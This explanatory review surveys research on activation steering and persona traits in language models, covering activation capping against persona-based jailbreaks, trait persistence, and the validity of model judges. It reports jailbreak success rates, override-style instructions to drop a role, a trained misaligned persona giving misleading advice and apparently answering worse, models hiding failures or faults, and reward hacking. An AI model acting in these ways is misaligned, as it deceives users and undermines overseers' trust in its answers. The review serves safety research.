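Steering in the other direction can protect a model from persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell it to play a character who would help with a harmful request. These jailbreaks worked on the three unsteered models between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, while the same kinds of question without a jailbreak got a harmful answer at most 4.5% of the time. Adding the axis to the activations made harmful answers less common, but it shifted them by the same amount at every token, including tokens where they were already in the normal range.

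Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection is too low. With p for the projection on the unit axis v and τ for the lowest value allowed,

h' = h + (τ − p)v if p is below τ,

h' = h otherwise.

If τ is 7 in the invented example, capping leaves the default assistant's activations of (5, 6) alone, because their projection is 7.8. Later in the conversation the activations are (4, 1), with a projection of 3.2. Capping adds 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (6.28, 4.04) and raises the projection to 7. Ordinary steering with the same push of 3.8 would also have raised the projection of the default activations, from 7.8 to 11.6.

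The name is slightly misleading because the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "floor" for this operation and "cap" for an upper limit.

To choose the floor, the researchers tried four percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses in many personas. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is also roughly where the average default response lies, so capping may adjust many tokens in ordinary replies. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, as capping a single layer was not enough.

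With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The researchers report no loss of capability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. A 60% reduction from the unsteered rates would still leave harmful answers to between about a quarter and just over a third of the jailbreaks.

The result may be somewhat optimistic because Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many of them on these jailbreaks and benchmarks. A floor on the projection could also make a model worse at fiction or harmless role-play, because requests for a particular literary voice lower the projection too. This is the most likely drawback, and none of the four benchmarks measures it.

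A lower rate of harmful responses doesn't always mean better judgement either. The judge counted a response as harmful only if someone could use it. In one example of ordinary steering toward the assistant, Qwen was asked to play a human trafficker and explain how it found victims. The steered model gave bland advice about recruiting and interviewing job candidates, without refusing or objecting. Its answer was much safer than the unsteered one, but mainly because it was useless.

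The 60% figure also comes from single prompts. For conversations that drifted, Lu and colleagues offer case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI. Unsteered Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while Qwen with capping hedged its claims about AI consciousness. In another, unsteered Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

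Capping changed what the models advised, which could matter a great deal to a vulnerable person. But there were only a few cases, and the researchers replayed messages that the simulated user had written in response to the unsteered model. A user might have reacted differently to the capped replies, by calming down or pushing harder. Running many new conversations with and without capping, and rating the advice, would show how often capping helps.

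### What capping holds in place

Capping raises the projection by construction, as ordinary steering does, so a higher projection afterwards isn't evidence that the model has kept its character. Capping also changes activations only along that one direction. In the invented example, activations of (8, −2) and (4, 1) both have a projection of 3.2. Capping moves them to (10.28, 1.04) and (6.28, 4.04), which both have a projection of 7 but are as far apart as before. If one represented an angel and the other a demon, capping would bring both closer to the assistant without removing the difference between them. Later layers might treat the two states more similarly after capping, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

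Staying near the default also does not guarantee good character. Kelkar and colleagues found that unsteered Qwen 3 32B was highly sycophantic, and a floor that keeps the model close to its default gives no reason to expect less sycophancy. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the assistant was never coherently defined, and that models fill in this underspecified fictional character with patterns from their training. If that is right, capping holds the model near a collection of habits, some of which its developers may not have wanted.

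The same floor can also mean different things in different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed an Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The similarity between two separate runs in the same language was 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation explains only part of the difference between languages.

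Yoo and colleagues compared the model's default responses with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. The average response was above the floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. The gaps were generally largest in languages with little text on the web. Although nobody had asked the model to play a role, its normal replies in those 30 languages would have counted as drift under the English floor. Yoo and colleagues measured only the projections and did not test capping in the other languages.

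A low projection in Swahili could mean that the model is less firmly an assistant in that language, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in such languages. It could also mean that the English axis is a poor measure of the Swahili assistant. The steering results don't settle the question. In nine languages, strong steering toward the assistant reduced the rate of harmful responses to a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The English axis therefore works fairly well for steering in other languages, even though a floor calibrated in English doesn't fit them. A language model translated all the prompts and no human checked them, so poor translations may account for some of the differences.

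### Steered traits over many turns

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that nearly all evaluations of steering use single prompts, which can't show whether a steered trait lasts through a conversation. They ran one of the few longer tests, on Llama 3.3 70B. They steered the model toward honesty while a system prompt told it to hide a failure from a user, and toward compassion while one told it to dismiss a distressed person. A second, unsteered copy of the model played the user, for 5 turns in the honesty test and 10 in the compassion test.

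Both traits lasted under constant steering strength. Honesty stayed close to the level of a model with an honest system prompt, and compassion also recovered. But the steered model repeated itself more than the unsteered one, and its coherence declined over the ten turns of the compassion conversations. Someone tracking only the trait scores would have concluded that the persona was stable.

Two other methods, like capping, steered a token only if its projection fell below a threshold. One moved the projection to a target value typical of the trait, and the other reflected it across the threshold. If the threshold is 2 and a token's projection is −1, capping would raise the projection to 2, while a full reflection would raise it to 5. Both methods maintained the traits with less repetition than constant steering, and the compassion conversations stayed coherent.

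In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. This is good evidence that the effect can last through many exchanges and change the outcome of a task, but an impostor can also lose by playing badly. The 80% figure is more convincing because, on this model, honesty steering with the target method also lowered scores on general benchmarks, while reflection preserved them better.

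Prompts and vectors fail in different ways, and the difference is clearer in longer conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, over 20 turns. The table gives the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| New steering method (CCS) | 93% | 80% |
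| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Best existing steering method (Linear-AcT) | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but lost the concept. With the new method, expression of the concept, measured separately from fluency, rose from 95% to 98%, so the method's overall decline must come mainly from less fluent text. Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, collapsed because the model got stuck in loops. The model stores its processed version of earlier tokens and reuses it for each new token, so the effects of steering earlier replies remain while the vector keeps acting on new replies.

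Steering can also fade. *DIAL* (2026) combined ten requests into one conversation and tested a steering adapter, a small trained component that changes the model's activations. From the second turn to the tenth, the adapter's score was 0.65 points lower than when the model received the same requests separately. The score for an instruction given only in the first turn had fallen to 0.20 by the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no steering. *DIAL*'s adapter had learned only from single replies, which may explain some of its decline. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) instead simulates a conversation during training and pulls the model's internal state back toward the persona's correct answer at every turn.

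AxBench's concepts are mostly topics and features of text, so the evidence about character traits comes mainly from Herbster and colleagues' conversations of 5 and 10 turns. The steering vector was active throughout those conversations, so it is unclear whether the earlier steered replies could have sustained the trait without it. Switching the vector off halfway through a conversation would test this.

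## The same trait by prompting, steering and training

If a steered trait is shallow, the cause may be steering itself, or traits in these models may be shallow however researchers produce them. Persona prompts also changed models' self-reports without reliably changing their behaviour, and a character description could override a steering vector, so neither method clearly produces deep traits. Several studies have given models the same traits by more than one method, using prompts, vectors or fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights.

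### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These included Big Five traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style cues such as double spacing. They prompted the model with "You are" followed by a description, and steered it by adding difference-in-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak also list fine-tuning among their methods but report no results for it.

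| Category | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style cues varied too much to support a single conclusion. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. This may be because each vector is an average over answers to 20 questions. A manner of speaking that appears in all the answers given as Marie Curie survives the averaging, but the discovery of radium may come up in only one or two and be mostly averaged out. A prompt containing her name lets the model recall whichever fact a question calls for.

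The high score for personality traits is harder to interpret because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model. Traits like those Zeng and colleagues call natural would score well under either method, even if neither had changed the model's behavior.

The steered text was also much less coherent than the prompted text (averaging 49.3, compared with about 88) and much less relevant to the question (44.0, compared with about 80). A steered model was therefore less usable than a prompted model with the same trait score.

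As the dose rose from 1 to 20, trait scores mostly rose and then fell, as in other experiments. Archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. This ranking differs from the one in the final comparison, where an extravert was easier to produce than a pirate. The difference may reflect different doses, but it weakens the case for a sharp distinction between disposition and knowledge.

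Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the examples with and without a behaviour did not predict how well its vector would work (correlation −0.045). The number of examples was a more useful guide. For the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent, presumably because averaging removed more of the incidental differences.

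### Examples, adapters and vectors for the Big Five

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B-IT in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. Their prompts gave example responses for all the Big Five traits, then asked the model to show one of those traits. For fine-tuning, they trained a low-rank adapter for each trait, which is a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. A classifier then scored how well the responses showed the trait, from 0 to 1.

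The table gives changes from the unmodified model. The MMLU figures are percentage points.

| Trait | Examples: trait | Examples: MMLU | Fine-tuning: trait | Fine-tuning: MMLU | Steering: trait | Steering: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 | −6 | +0.78 | 0 | +0.64 | −14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 | −7 | +0.97 | −13 | +0.44 | −45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 | −8 | +0.95 | −15 | +0.50 | −25 |
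| Openness | +0.24 | −7 | +0.21 | −9 | +0.10 | −3 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 | −7 | +0.78 | +1 | +0.29 | −43 |

In Handa and colleagues' experiments, steering changed every trait less than prompting or training did. It also lowered MMLU scores the most for every trait except openness, which it hardly changed. These results are less favorable to steering than the paper's description of it as a middle ground between the other two methods.

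A drop of 45 points would take a model from 70% correct to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Handa and colleagues had a second model extract each answer from a written response, so garbled text would have lowered scores even when the steered model still knew the answer. That may explain why their losses were so large, while the steered models of Izawa and colleagues kept their MMLU scores despite writing much worse prose. The results on BBQ, a test of social bias, also look like general disruption, because steering toward agreeableness and toward neuroticism shifted the bias score by the same amount, −29.7, although the two traits have little in common.

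The comparison may favour fine-tuning somewhat, because the classifier and the fine-tuning data came from the same earlier project. It also covers only one very small model. With Llama-3-8B, examples and adapters again produced strong traits, and MMLU fell by at most 4 points, but the main results don't include steering. *PERSONA* claims that its vectors match fine-tuning at controlling personality, so steering may not rank last elsewhere as it did on Gemma.

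The results also depend on the steering method. *The Steerable Self* compares three interventions on small Llama chat models. Activation addition responded most consistently to changes in steering strength, whether raising or lowering a trait, and increased judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Probe steering, which takes its direction from a model trained to detect the trait, did not reliably change behaviour. Neither did ablation, which removes a direction from the activations.

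Sheta's abstract for *Not Neurotic Enough!*, apparently about the same experiments, adds that agreeableness and extraversion responded best to steering and that neuroticism resisted it in both directions. But when Handa and colleagues steered a Gemma model, neuroticism moved slightly more than agreeableness. A failure to steer a trait in one model is therefore weak evidence about the trait itself.

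### Training a character and trying to break it

AI companies commonly train a character into their assistants. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for this in *Open Character Training* and tested whether the resulting personas hold under pressure. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and misaligned ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

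The method starts from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the persona. In the first stage, called distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, uses the constitution to answer questions in character, and the researchers train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then generates 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on this text.

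Maiya and colleagues tested how well the personas held up by adding instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its true self. A classifier then predicted the persona from the response. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to being the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

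This is good evidence that training changes a model's default voice, but it doesn't let us rank the three methods by how deeply they change the model. A prompted model has two conflicting instructions and may drop the role simply because it follows the later one. Steering applies the same push toward the trait whatever the user asks. For a trained model, the sarcastic or loving voice may now be the natural one, in which case staying in character obeys the instruction.

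In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every identification is correct, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. The scores were between 0.66 and 0.84 after distillation alone, so training on self-written text helped the persona recover from an out-of-character start. The researchers did not give prompted or steered models this test, and a single ordinary reply is mild pressure compared with a long conversation.

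GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, also rated the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the trained models had learned to imitate GLM 4.5 Air's answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model-based judges may introduce circularity.

It is less clear whether the trained characters differ in more than style. The researchers describe the change as one of "manner over content". In their example, all the personas declined to help a user who asked where to buy steroids, each in its own voice.

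The paper also measures revealed preferences. A model was told to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and a judge guessed which one it had adopted. After training for the loving persona, the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This method avoids asking a model to describe itself, but most of the choices are between ways of talking.

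The misaligned persona gives stronger evidence of a change in content. Its constitution calls for advice that sounds helpful but may mislead. After training, Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Gemma's fell only from 60.6% to 56.8%, and Qwen's by less than a percentage point. Training Llama on the loving persona lowered its score by only about 2 points, so training in general does not explain the larger drop. The misaligned Llama may have been choosing wrong answers, as its constitution implies, or it may have lost some knowledge by training on subtly wrong answers.

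### Adapters with a dose

*Persona Cartography* (2026) applies a modified version of this training to the Big Five. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each trait, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With W for the model's weights and ΔW for the change an adapter makes, they used

W' = W + sΔW,

where s is a scale that works like a steering dose. Each trait changed fairly steadily with s, and benchmark scores held at moderate scales.

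The adapters also combined better than many steering vectors have. In Llama-3.1-8B, combining a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier moved each trait about as far as that trait's adapter did alone. Reversing an amplifier's sign had much the same effect as using the corresponding suppressor, whereas subtracting Sun and Zhang's altruism vector did not reliably make a model selfish.

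In Llama-3.1-8B, questionnaire answers and judged text both changed in the intended direction. The researchers tested the other models mainly on the questionnaire and MMLU. Llama seems to show the coherence between questionnaire answers and text that many steered models lack, but the researchers had trained it for both results. The constitution states how much of the trait the model has, and the later training text includes the model's own descriptions of itself. A model can learn to describe itself as careful and to write carefully without a single disposition causing both.

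Behaviour outside the training data is a better test. When Gemma-3-27B faced problems it could not solve, the neuroticism adapters raised or lowered the frustration in its replies over eight turns. Another test measured how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user challenged it. The agreeableness amplifier changed this rate only slightly more than a control adapter did, although the control's constitution specified no change in any of the five traits. Some of the effect therefore came from the training procedure rather than from agreeableness.

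In 15-turn conversations with Llama, a system prompt reduced openness at first, but the effect faded. The adapter and activation capping both kept openness low throughout. The three methods were not matched in strength, so the effect of a stronger prompt might have lasted longer.

### Learning from another model's work

Training changes a trait much less when the examples aren't designed to display it. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents carry out everyday tasks such as planning a trip. The paper defined 23 habits, including when an agent asks questions, when it searches the web and what it does about missing information. A judge model labelled what each agent did, and the frequency of each label gave the agent's profile.

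To compare two profiles, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − average over habits of ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the two agents' frequencies for the same label. Suppose that one agent asks a question in 80% of tasks and another in 30%, and the only other label is "does not ask". The difference is 0.5 for each label, so half the sum is 0.5 and the similarity on this habit is also 0.5.

Song and colleagues then trained Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 doing such tasks, and tested it on tasks outside the training set. Its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after training to imitate the records, and 0.607 after training to prefer Opus's records to Gemma's own. Neither change was statistically significant. The trained models remained much closer to the original Gemma, with similarities of 0.908 and 0.932.

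Prompting was more successful, but its effects were mostly superficial. When asked to adopt its rarest behaviour for each habit, Gemma showed those behaviours 21.5% of the time on average, up from 3.3%, with very large differences between habits.

| Requested behaviour | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Use decorative symbols extensively | 3.2% | 96.5% |
| Search the web only after a first answer | 4.7% | 28.3% |
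| Cite sources throughout | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Handle missing information in its rarest way | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Without a steering vector, the model changed its decoration almost completely but still handled missing information the same way. Some behaviours may be rare because few tasks allow them, which would limit the effect of any method. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's working habits can resist change even when its appearance changes easily, whether or not the method alters activations.

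Essays by people with a given personality are not much better as training data. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. Each of the five traits is either high or low, so there are 32 possible profiles. Fine-tuning made the models' questionnaire answers 15 to 33% less variable, but no fine-tuned model reproduced more than two profiles. Gemma-7B had the best result, reproducing three before it was fine-tuned.

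Results for single traits looked better, but a method that gets each trait right 60% of the time will get all five right only about 8% of the time if the errors are independent. Stable answers don't make up for this, since a model that always picked the middle of the scale would be perfectly stable.

Differences in training data probably explain part of the contrast with *Open Character Training*. Every training answer in that method came from a model instructed to show the trait, while a record of someone planning a trip is mostly about the trip. The tests also differ, since Maiya and colleagues mainly measured voice and Song and colleagues mainly measured working habits. Running the character-trained models on Song and colleagues' tasks would show whether better data changes habits as well.

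### When methods disagree about a trait

A steering vector can reproduce much of the effect of training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) examines training that made Gemma-2-27B more robust to prompts that inject a persona. The researchers extracted a single direction from the resulting shift in activations and added it to the original model. This recovered about 83% of the gain in robustness, or about 94% excluding attacks presented as fiction. The result doesn't show that researchers could have found the same vector from descriptions of a moral character, without training the model first.

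The effect of prompting depends on the model's earlier training, so prompting is not a fixed standard for comparison either. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that persona prompts had little effect on models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and more effect on models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Prompting and steering for the same trait can also affect refusal of harmful requests differently, and *Persona Non Grata* finds that the difference depends on the model.

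In these comparisons, "the same trait" usually means that researchers started from the same word and a judge or classifier recognised the trait in the model's output. That is enough for someone who wants a chatbot to sound warmer, but not for predicting what the chatbot will do, because each method works differently. A prompt gives the model a description to interpret, a steering vector adds the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of text, and an adapter reproduces whatever behaviour was reinforced in training.

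A stronger claim would be that an agreeable prompt, steering vector and adapter lead a model to make the same choices in situations that weren't used to create any of them. If they did, it would be reasonable to speak of one trait with three causes. If the prompted model held firm on a fact and the steered model gave in, we would have to define whether agreeableness includes giving in before we could say which model was truly agreeable. Neither Handa and colleagues' classifier nor a questionnaire can provide that definition.

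## What evidence a claim about a steered model's behaviour needs

Anyone who says that steering made a model honest is predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tested. For example, an honest model should admit a mistake in its own code, and tell a customer about a fault even if that might lose the sale. A more candid tone is not evidence that the steered model will do either of these things.

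### Where a change of tone misleads

A model can sound careful and still misreport a result, so a safety auditor who approves it because its answers are full of caveats could be making a mistake. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) demonstrates this using prompts instead of steering. The model was given a summary of a study's results. When told to be brutally critical of a study with a genuine effect, it used 9.6 hedging words per response, compared with 4.6 under neutral instructions, and 97% of its responses cast unwarranted doubt on the result. When the study's apparent effect came from a confound, the same instruction changed the tone in 83% of responses, and the conclusion was always right.

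A judge model assigned these labels and didn't apply them strictly. The "tone only" label was meant for responses with a correct conclusion, but the judge gave it to all 30 critical responses about the genuine effect, including the 29 it had also marked as factually wrong. The factual-error labels are therefore easier to interpret than the tone labels.

Audits of agents have a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues labelled the agentic trait "ethical" as natural in both models. Their example question describes a task that another agent has abandoned and asks, "How would you proceed?" The judge rates the reply, so the result reflects how the models describe their plans. An auditor would also need to see the models carry out the task.

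Researchers sometimes give a model a bad trait on purpose, to study it or to test a safeguard. If the steering vector mainly makes the model sound like a villain, a safeguard can pass the test by detecting that tone but miss a model that does harm politely. The trait may also be less complete than its score suggests. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This produced the trait, but refusals still appeared in the model's written reasoning.

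Simulations of people depend even more directly on decisions. A company that wants to know how anxious customers would react to a price rise needs simulated customers who make anxious choices, and it learns little from ones who only mention their worries. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with 11 decision tasks in 14 unsteered models. On a five-point scale for neuroticism, GLM-5 scored 1.08 on the questionnaire and 3.39 on the decisions, while the people in the study averaged 2.82 and 2.89.

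Close agreement between a model's questionnaire answers and its decisions isn't enough either, because a model that shows little personality of any kind can also produce it. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, had the smallest overall gap of any model, less than half the gap in people, mainly because its questionnaire answers and most of its decisions were near the middle of the scale.

### One judge in several roles

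In *ActTraitBench*, a judge model, GPT-5.4, scored each decision from the number a model chose and the explanation it gave, so the score is partly a rating of the explanation. Many steering experiments use a judge at more stages. In Sun and Zhang's games, one judge filtered the examples, rated the trait and extracted the decisions.

Suppose the judge scores reassuring language as forgiveness. The filter then keeps reassuring responses, and the vector computed from them points toward reassuring language. Steering with that vector makes the model write more of it, so the forgiveness score rises even if the model's choices are no more forgiving. This could explain why forgiving words accompanied unforgiving choices in those games. A judge can extract a decision fairly reliably when the response states a sum of money, but it may infer the decision from the tone when the response is vague.

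Some experiments also use the judge's scores to choose the dose. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested doses from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per setting, and then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. It kept the dose with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 75. The same judge then scored the results on the same kind of question. The paper describes this as the best case for trait expression, and it is likely to be optimistic. With only five questions per setting, the chosen setting will often have scored highest by chance.

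Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, although it was also one of the two models they were auditing. To check it, they compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on responses from a third model and found similar dose curves. The check covered 3 of the 53 traits and, because gpt-oss-20b wrote none of the responses, couldn't show whether it rates its own fairly.

*PERSONA* addresses the concern about circularity by comparing its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with three human experts and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 200 responses. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' ratings, and Claude was about as reliable. The judge is therefore unlikely to have been finding traits that people couldn't see. But the experts read the same text as the judge, so reassuring language could mislead them too. Adding human raters or a second judge helps with one model's quirks, but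 if the wording sways all readers in the same way, researchers need a measure that doesn't involve reading the text.

### How closely ratings follow wording

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, varied personality and style separately. They had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another model. GPT-5.2's prompt asked for a high level of one Big Five trait, an emotional or rational style, both a trait and a style, or neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's personality.

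Style changed the ratings even when the prompt requested no trait. An emotional style made the model seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable. A rational style made it seem more conscientious, but less extraverted and less open. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating came from the two kinds of instruction in casual chat.

| Trait rated | Trait instruction | Style instruction |
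|---|---|---|
| Openness | 73.0% | 5.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| Extraversion | 32.9% | 19.7% |
| Agreeableness | 9.5% | 45.4% |
| Neuroticism | 73.1% | 7.2% |

Asking for a style affected conscientiousness and agreeableness scores far more than asking for the trait did. One reason may be that GPT-5.2 already sounded conscientious and agreeable, so the trait instructions had little to add. A rational style might also have made the model more careful in substance, but that can't be judged from a chat without a task. Still, a steering vector that made a model's language more measured could plausibly raise its conscientiousness score without making it check its work.

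Judge models can also respond to surface features more than people do. In Contreras's study, the judge models' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People seem to have counted something other than length as verbosity, such as needless disclaimers.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found a larger difference for sycophancy. Their questionnaire measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Human readers rated a chatbot prompted to be sycophantic only slightly more excited than one prompted to challenge the user (3.93 and 3.51 out of 5). Claude Sonnet 4.5, rating conversations from the same pool, gave them 4.53 and 2.32, and the other two judge models also gave them very different scores. The judges may have applied one overall impression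 of each chatbot to every question. In that case, their separate scores for agreement and excitement would be weak evidence of which of the two had changed.

### How well judges match people

Judges are most reliable when the category is concrete. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) had GPT-4o classify whether responses were refusals, and a human annotator agreed with it in 248 of 250 cases.

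Sycophancy is harder to judge. In *PersistBench* (2026), the judge gave the same sycophancy score as a person in 54% of 50 cases and came within one point in 84%. *PersistBench* suggests that subtle differences in tone and validation can move a score by several points. Contreras found that human and judge ratings of whole models correlated at 0.63 for guardedness but only 0.25 for deference, the factor closest to obedience. The study covered 25 models, too few to rule out a correlation of zero for deference.

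A model judge gives better results when asked what position a response takes than when asked how sycophantic it seems. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) labels agreement and disagreement with the user separately from politeness and empathy. GPT-4.1 matched the majority of three human annotators with a kappa above 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o matched the human majority 81.5% of the time on a similar question, whether a response implies that the user did something wrong. The annotators agreed with each other 75.2% of the time, but this doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because a majority vote is less noisy than one annotator's label.

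Two judge models that agree can still both be wrong. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), researchers checked 100 cases on which two judge models had agreed, and changed 10 from acceptable to sycophantic. They also reviewed 530 tutoring responses on which the judges had disagreed, and decided that 520 were sycophantic.

Some validation tests are also too easy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) had people compare responses that the judge had scored below 20 with responses it had scored above 70. Like the human check that Izawa and colleagues ran, this shows that the judge gets large differences right. A steering result that depends on a rise from 40 to 55 would need a check on responses with similarly close scores.

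### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what its name suggests. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it stays distinct from measures of other traits. By the same standards, a vector that increases honesty should raise it in questionnaires, conversation and decisions, without changing unrelated traits such as tidiness.

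Measures can also agree because they share a format, which psychologists call common-method variance. Response bias in personality questionnaires is one example. A judge biased towards fluent, friendly responses may likewise rate them highly for honesty, patience and curiosity.

Campbell and Fiske's classic check measures several traits by several methods. In an invented example, an honesty questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with honest decisions and at 0.7 with a tidiness questionnaire. Honesty and tidiness have little in common, so the 0.7 suggests that the scores depend more on the questionnaire format than on the trait, even though the 0.5 alone would look like good convergent validity.

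*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies this check to models prompted to imitate users. Different measures of the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73, and 99% of these correlations were significantly above zero. But the correlation exceeded those between different traits measured by the same method in only 71% of tests, and 68% passed all three of the study's criteria. Reporting only the 0.73 would have made the results look much better. Respectfulness and emotional volatility did well, but the measures distinguished creative imagination and intellectual curiosity poorly from other traits.

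Many studies check only convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models for measurement. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 of these tasks and rarely tested other kinds of validity.

Zeng and colleagues' audit shows why the omission matters. A psychologist marked 7 of their 17 clinician traits as desirable. Six of those 7 were natural in both models, while none of the undesirable traits were. The researchers conclude that the models' defaults follow the norms they were trained on. But they would see much the same pattern if the judge gave any competent response high marks for every flattering adjective. They could test this by having the judge rate responses that are empathetic but untrustworthy, and others that are trustworthy but unempathetic.

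Steering experiments need the same check on tasks. Wu and Henriksson had GPT-5.2 grade short school answers written by steered models. Steering Qwen3-4B toward humour lowered its average grade by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the failures they describe across their models include invented evidence and contradictions. Steering therefore changed more than style, but the reversed vectors also lowered Qwen3-4B's grades, so the drop can't be attributed to humour. Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often act as general disturbances. In Qwen3-32B, none of the effects on answer quality were statistically significant.

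It can be hard to say which traits steering should leave unchanged. Rehani and colleagues found that readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, so a vector that reduces sycophancy might reasonably reduce perceived empathy too. Psychology offers limited guidance because models of how human traits relate describe language models' questionnaire answers poorly, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). Researchers therefore have to state beforehand which measures they expect to change and which they don't.

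### A large change in score and a small change in decisions

Suppose a model sells used laptops through an online form. Every laptop in the test has a fault, and the form has a box for declaring it. Steering with an honesty vector raises a judge's honesty score for the model's messages to buyers from 20 to 80, but the share of faults the model declares rises only from 50% to 52%.

The steered model's messages sound much more honest, at least to this judge, but the model still hides 48% of the faults, so it isn't fair to say that steering made it honest.

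Whether the researchers can conclude that steering slightly increased declarations depends on the number of laptops they test. With 200 in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 12. The vector might have reduced declarations, increased them noticeably or done nothing, so the researchers can't conclude that steering had no effect on decisions either. With 10,000 laptops in each condition, the interval runs from a rise of about 0.6 points to one of about 3.4. The researchers could then say that declarations rose a little, and that on this task the vector changed the messages far more than the decisions. They would still need a control vector to show that the rise had anything to do with honesty.

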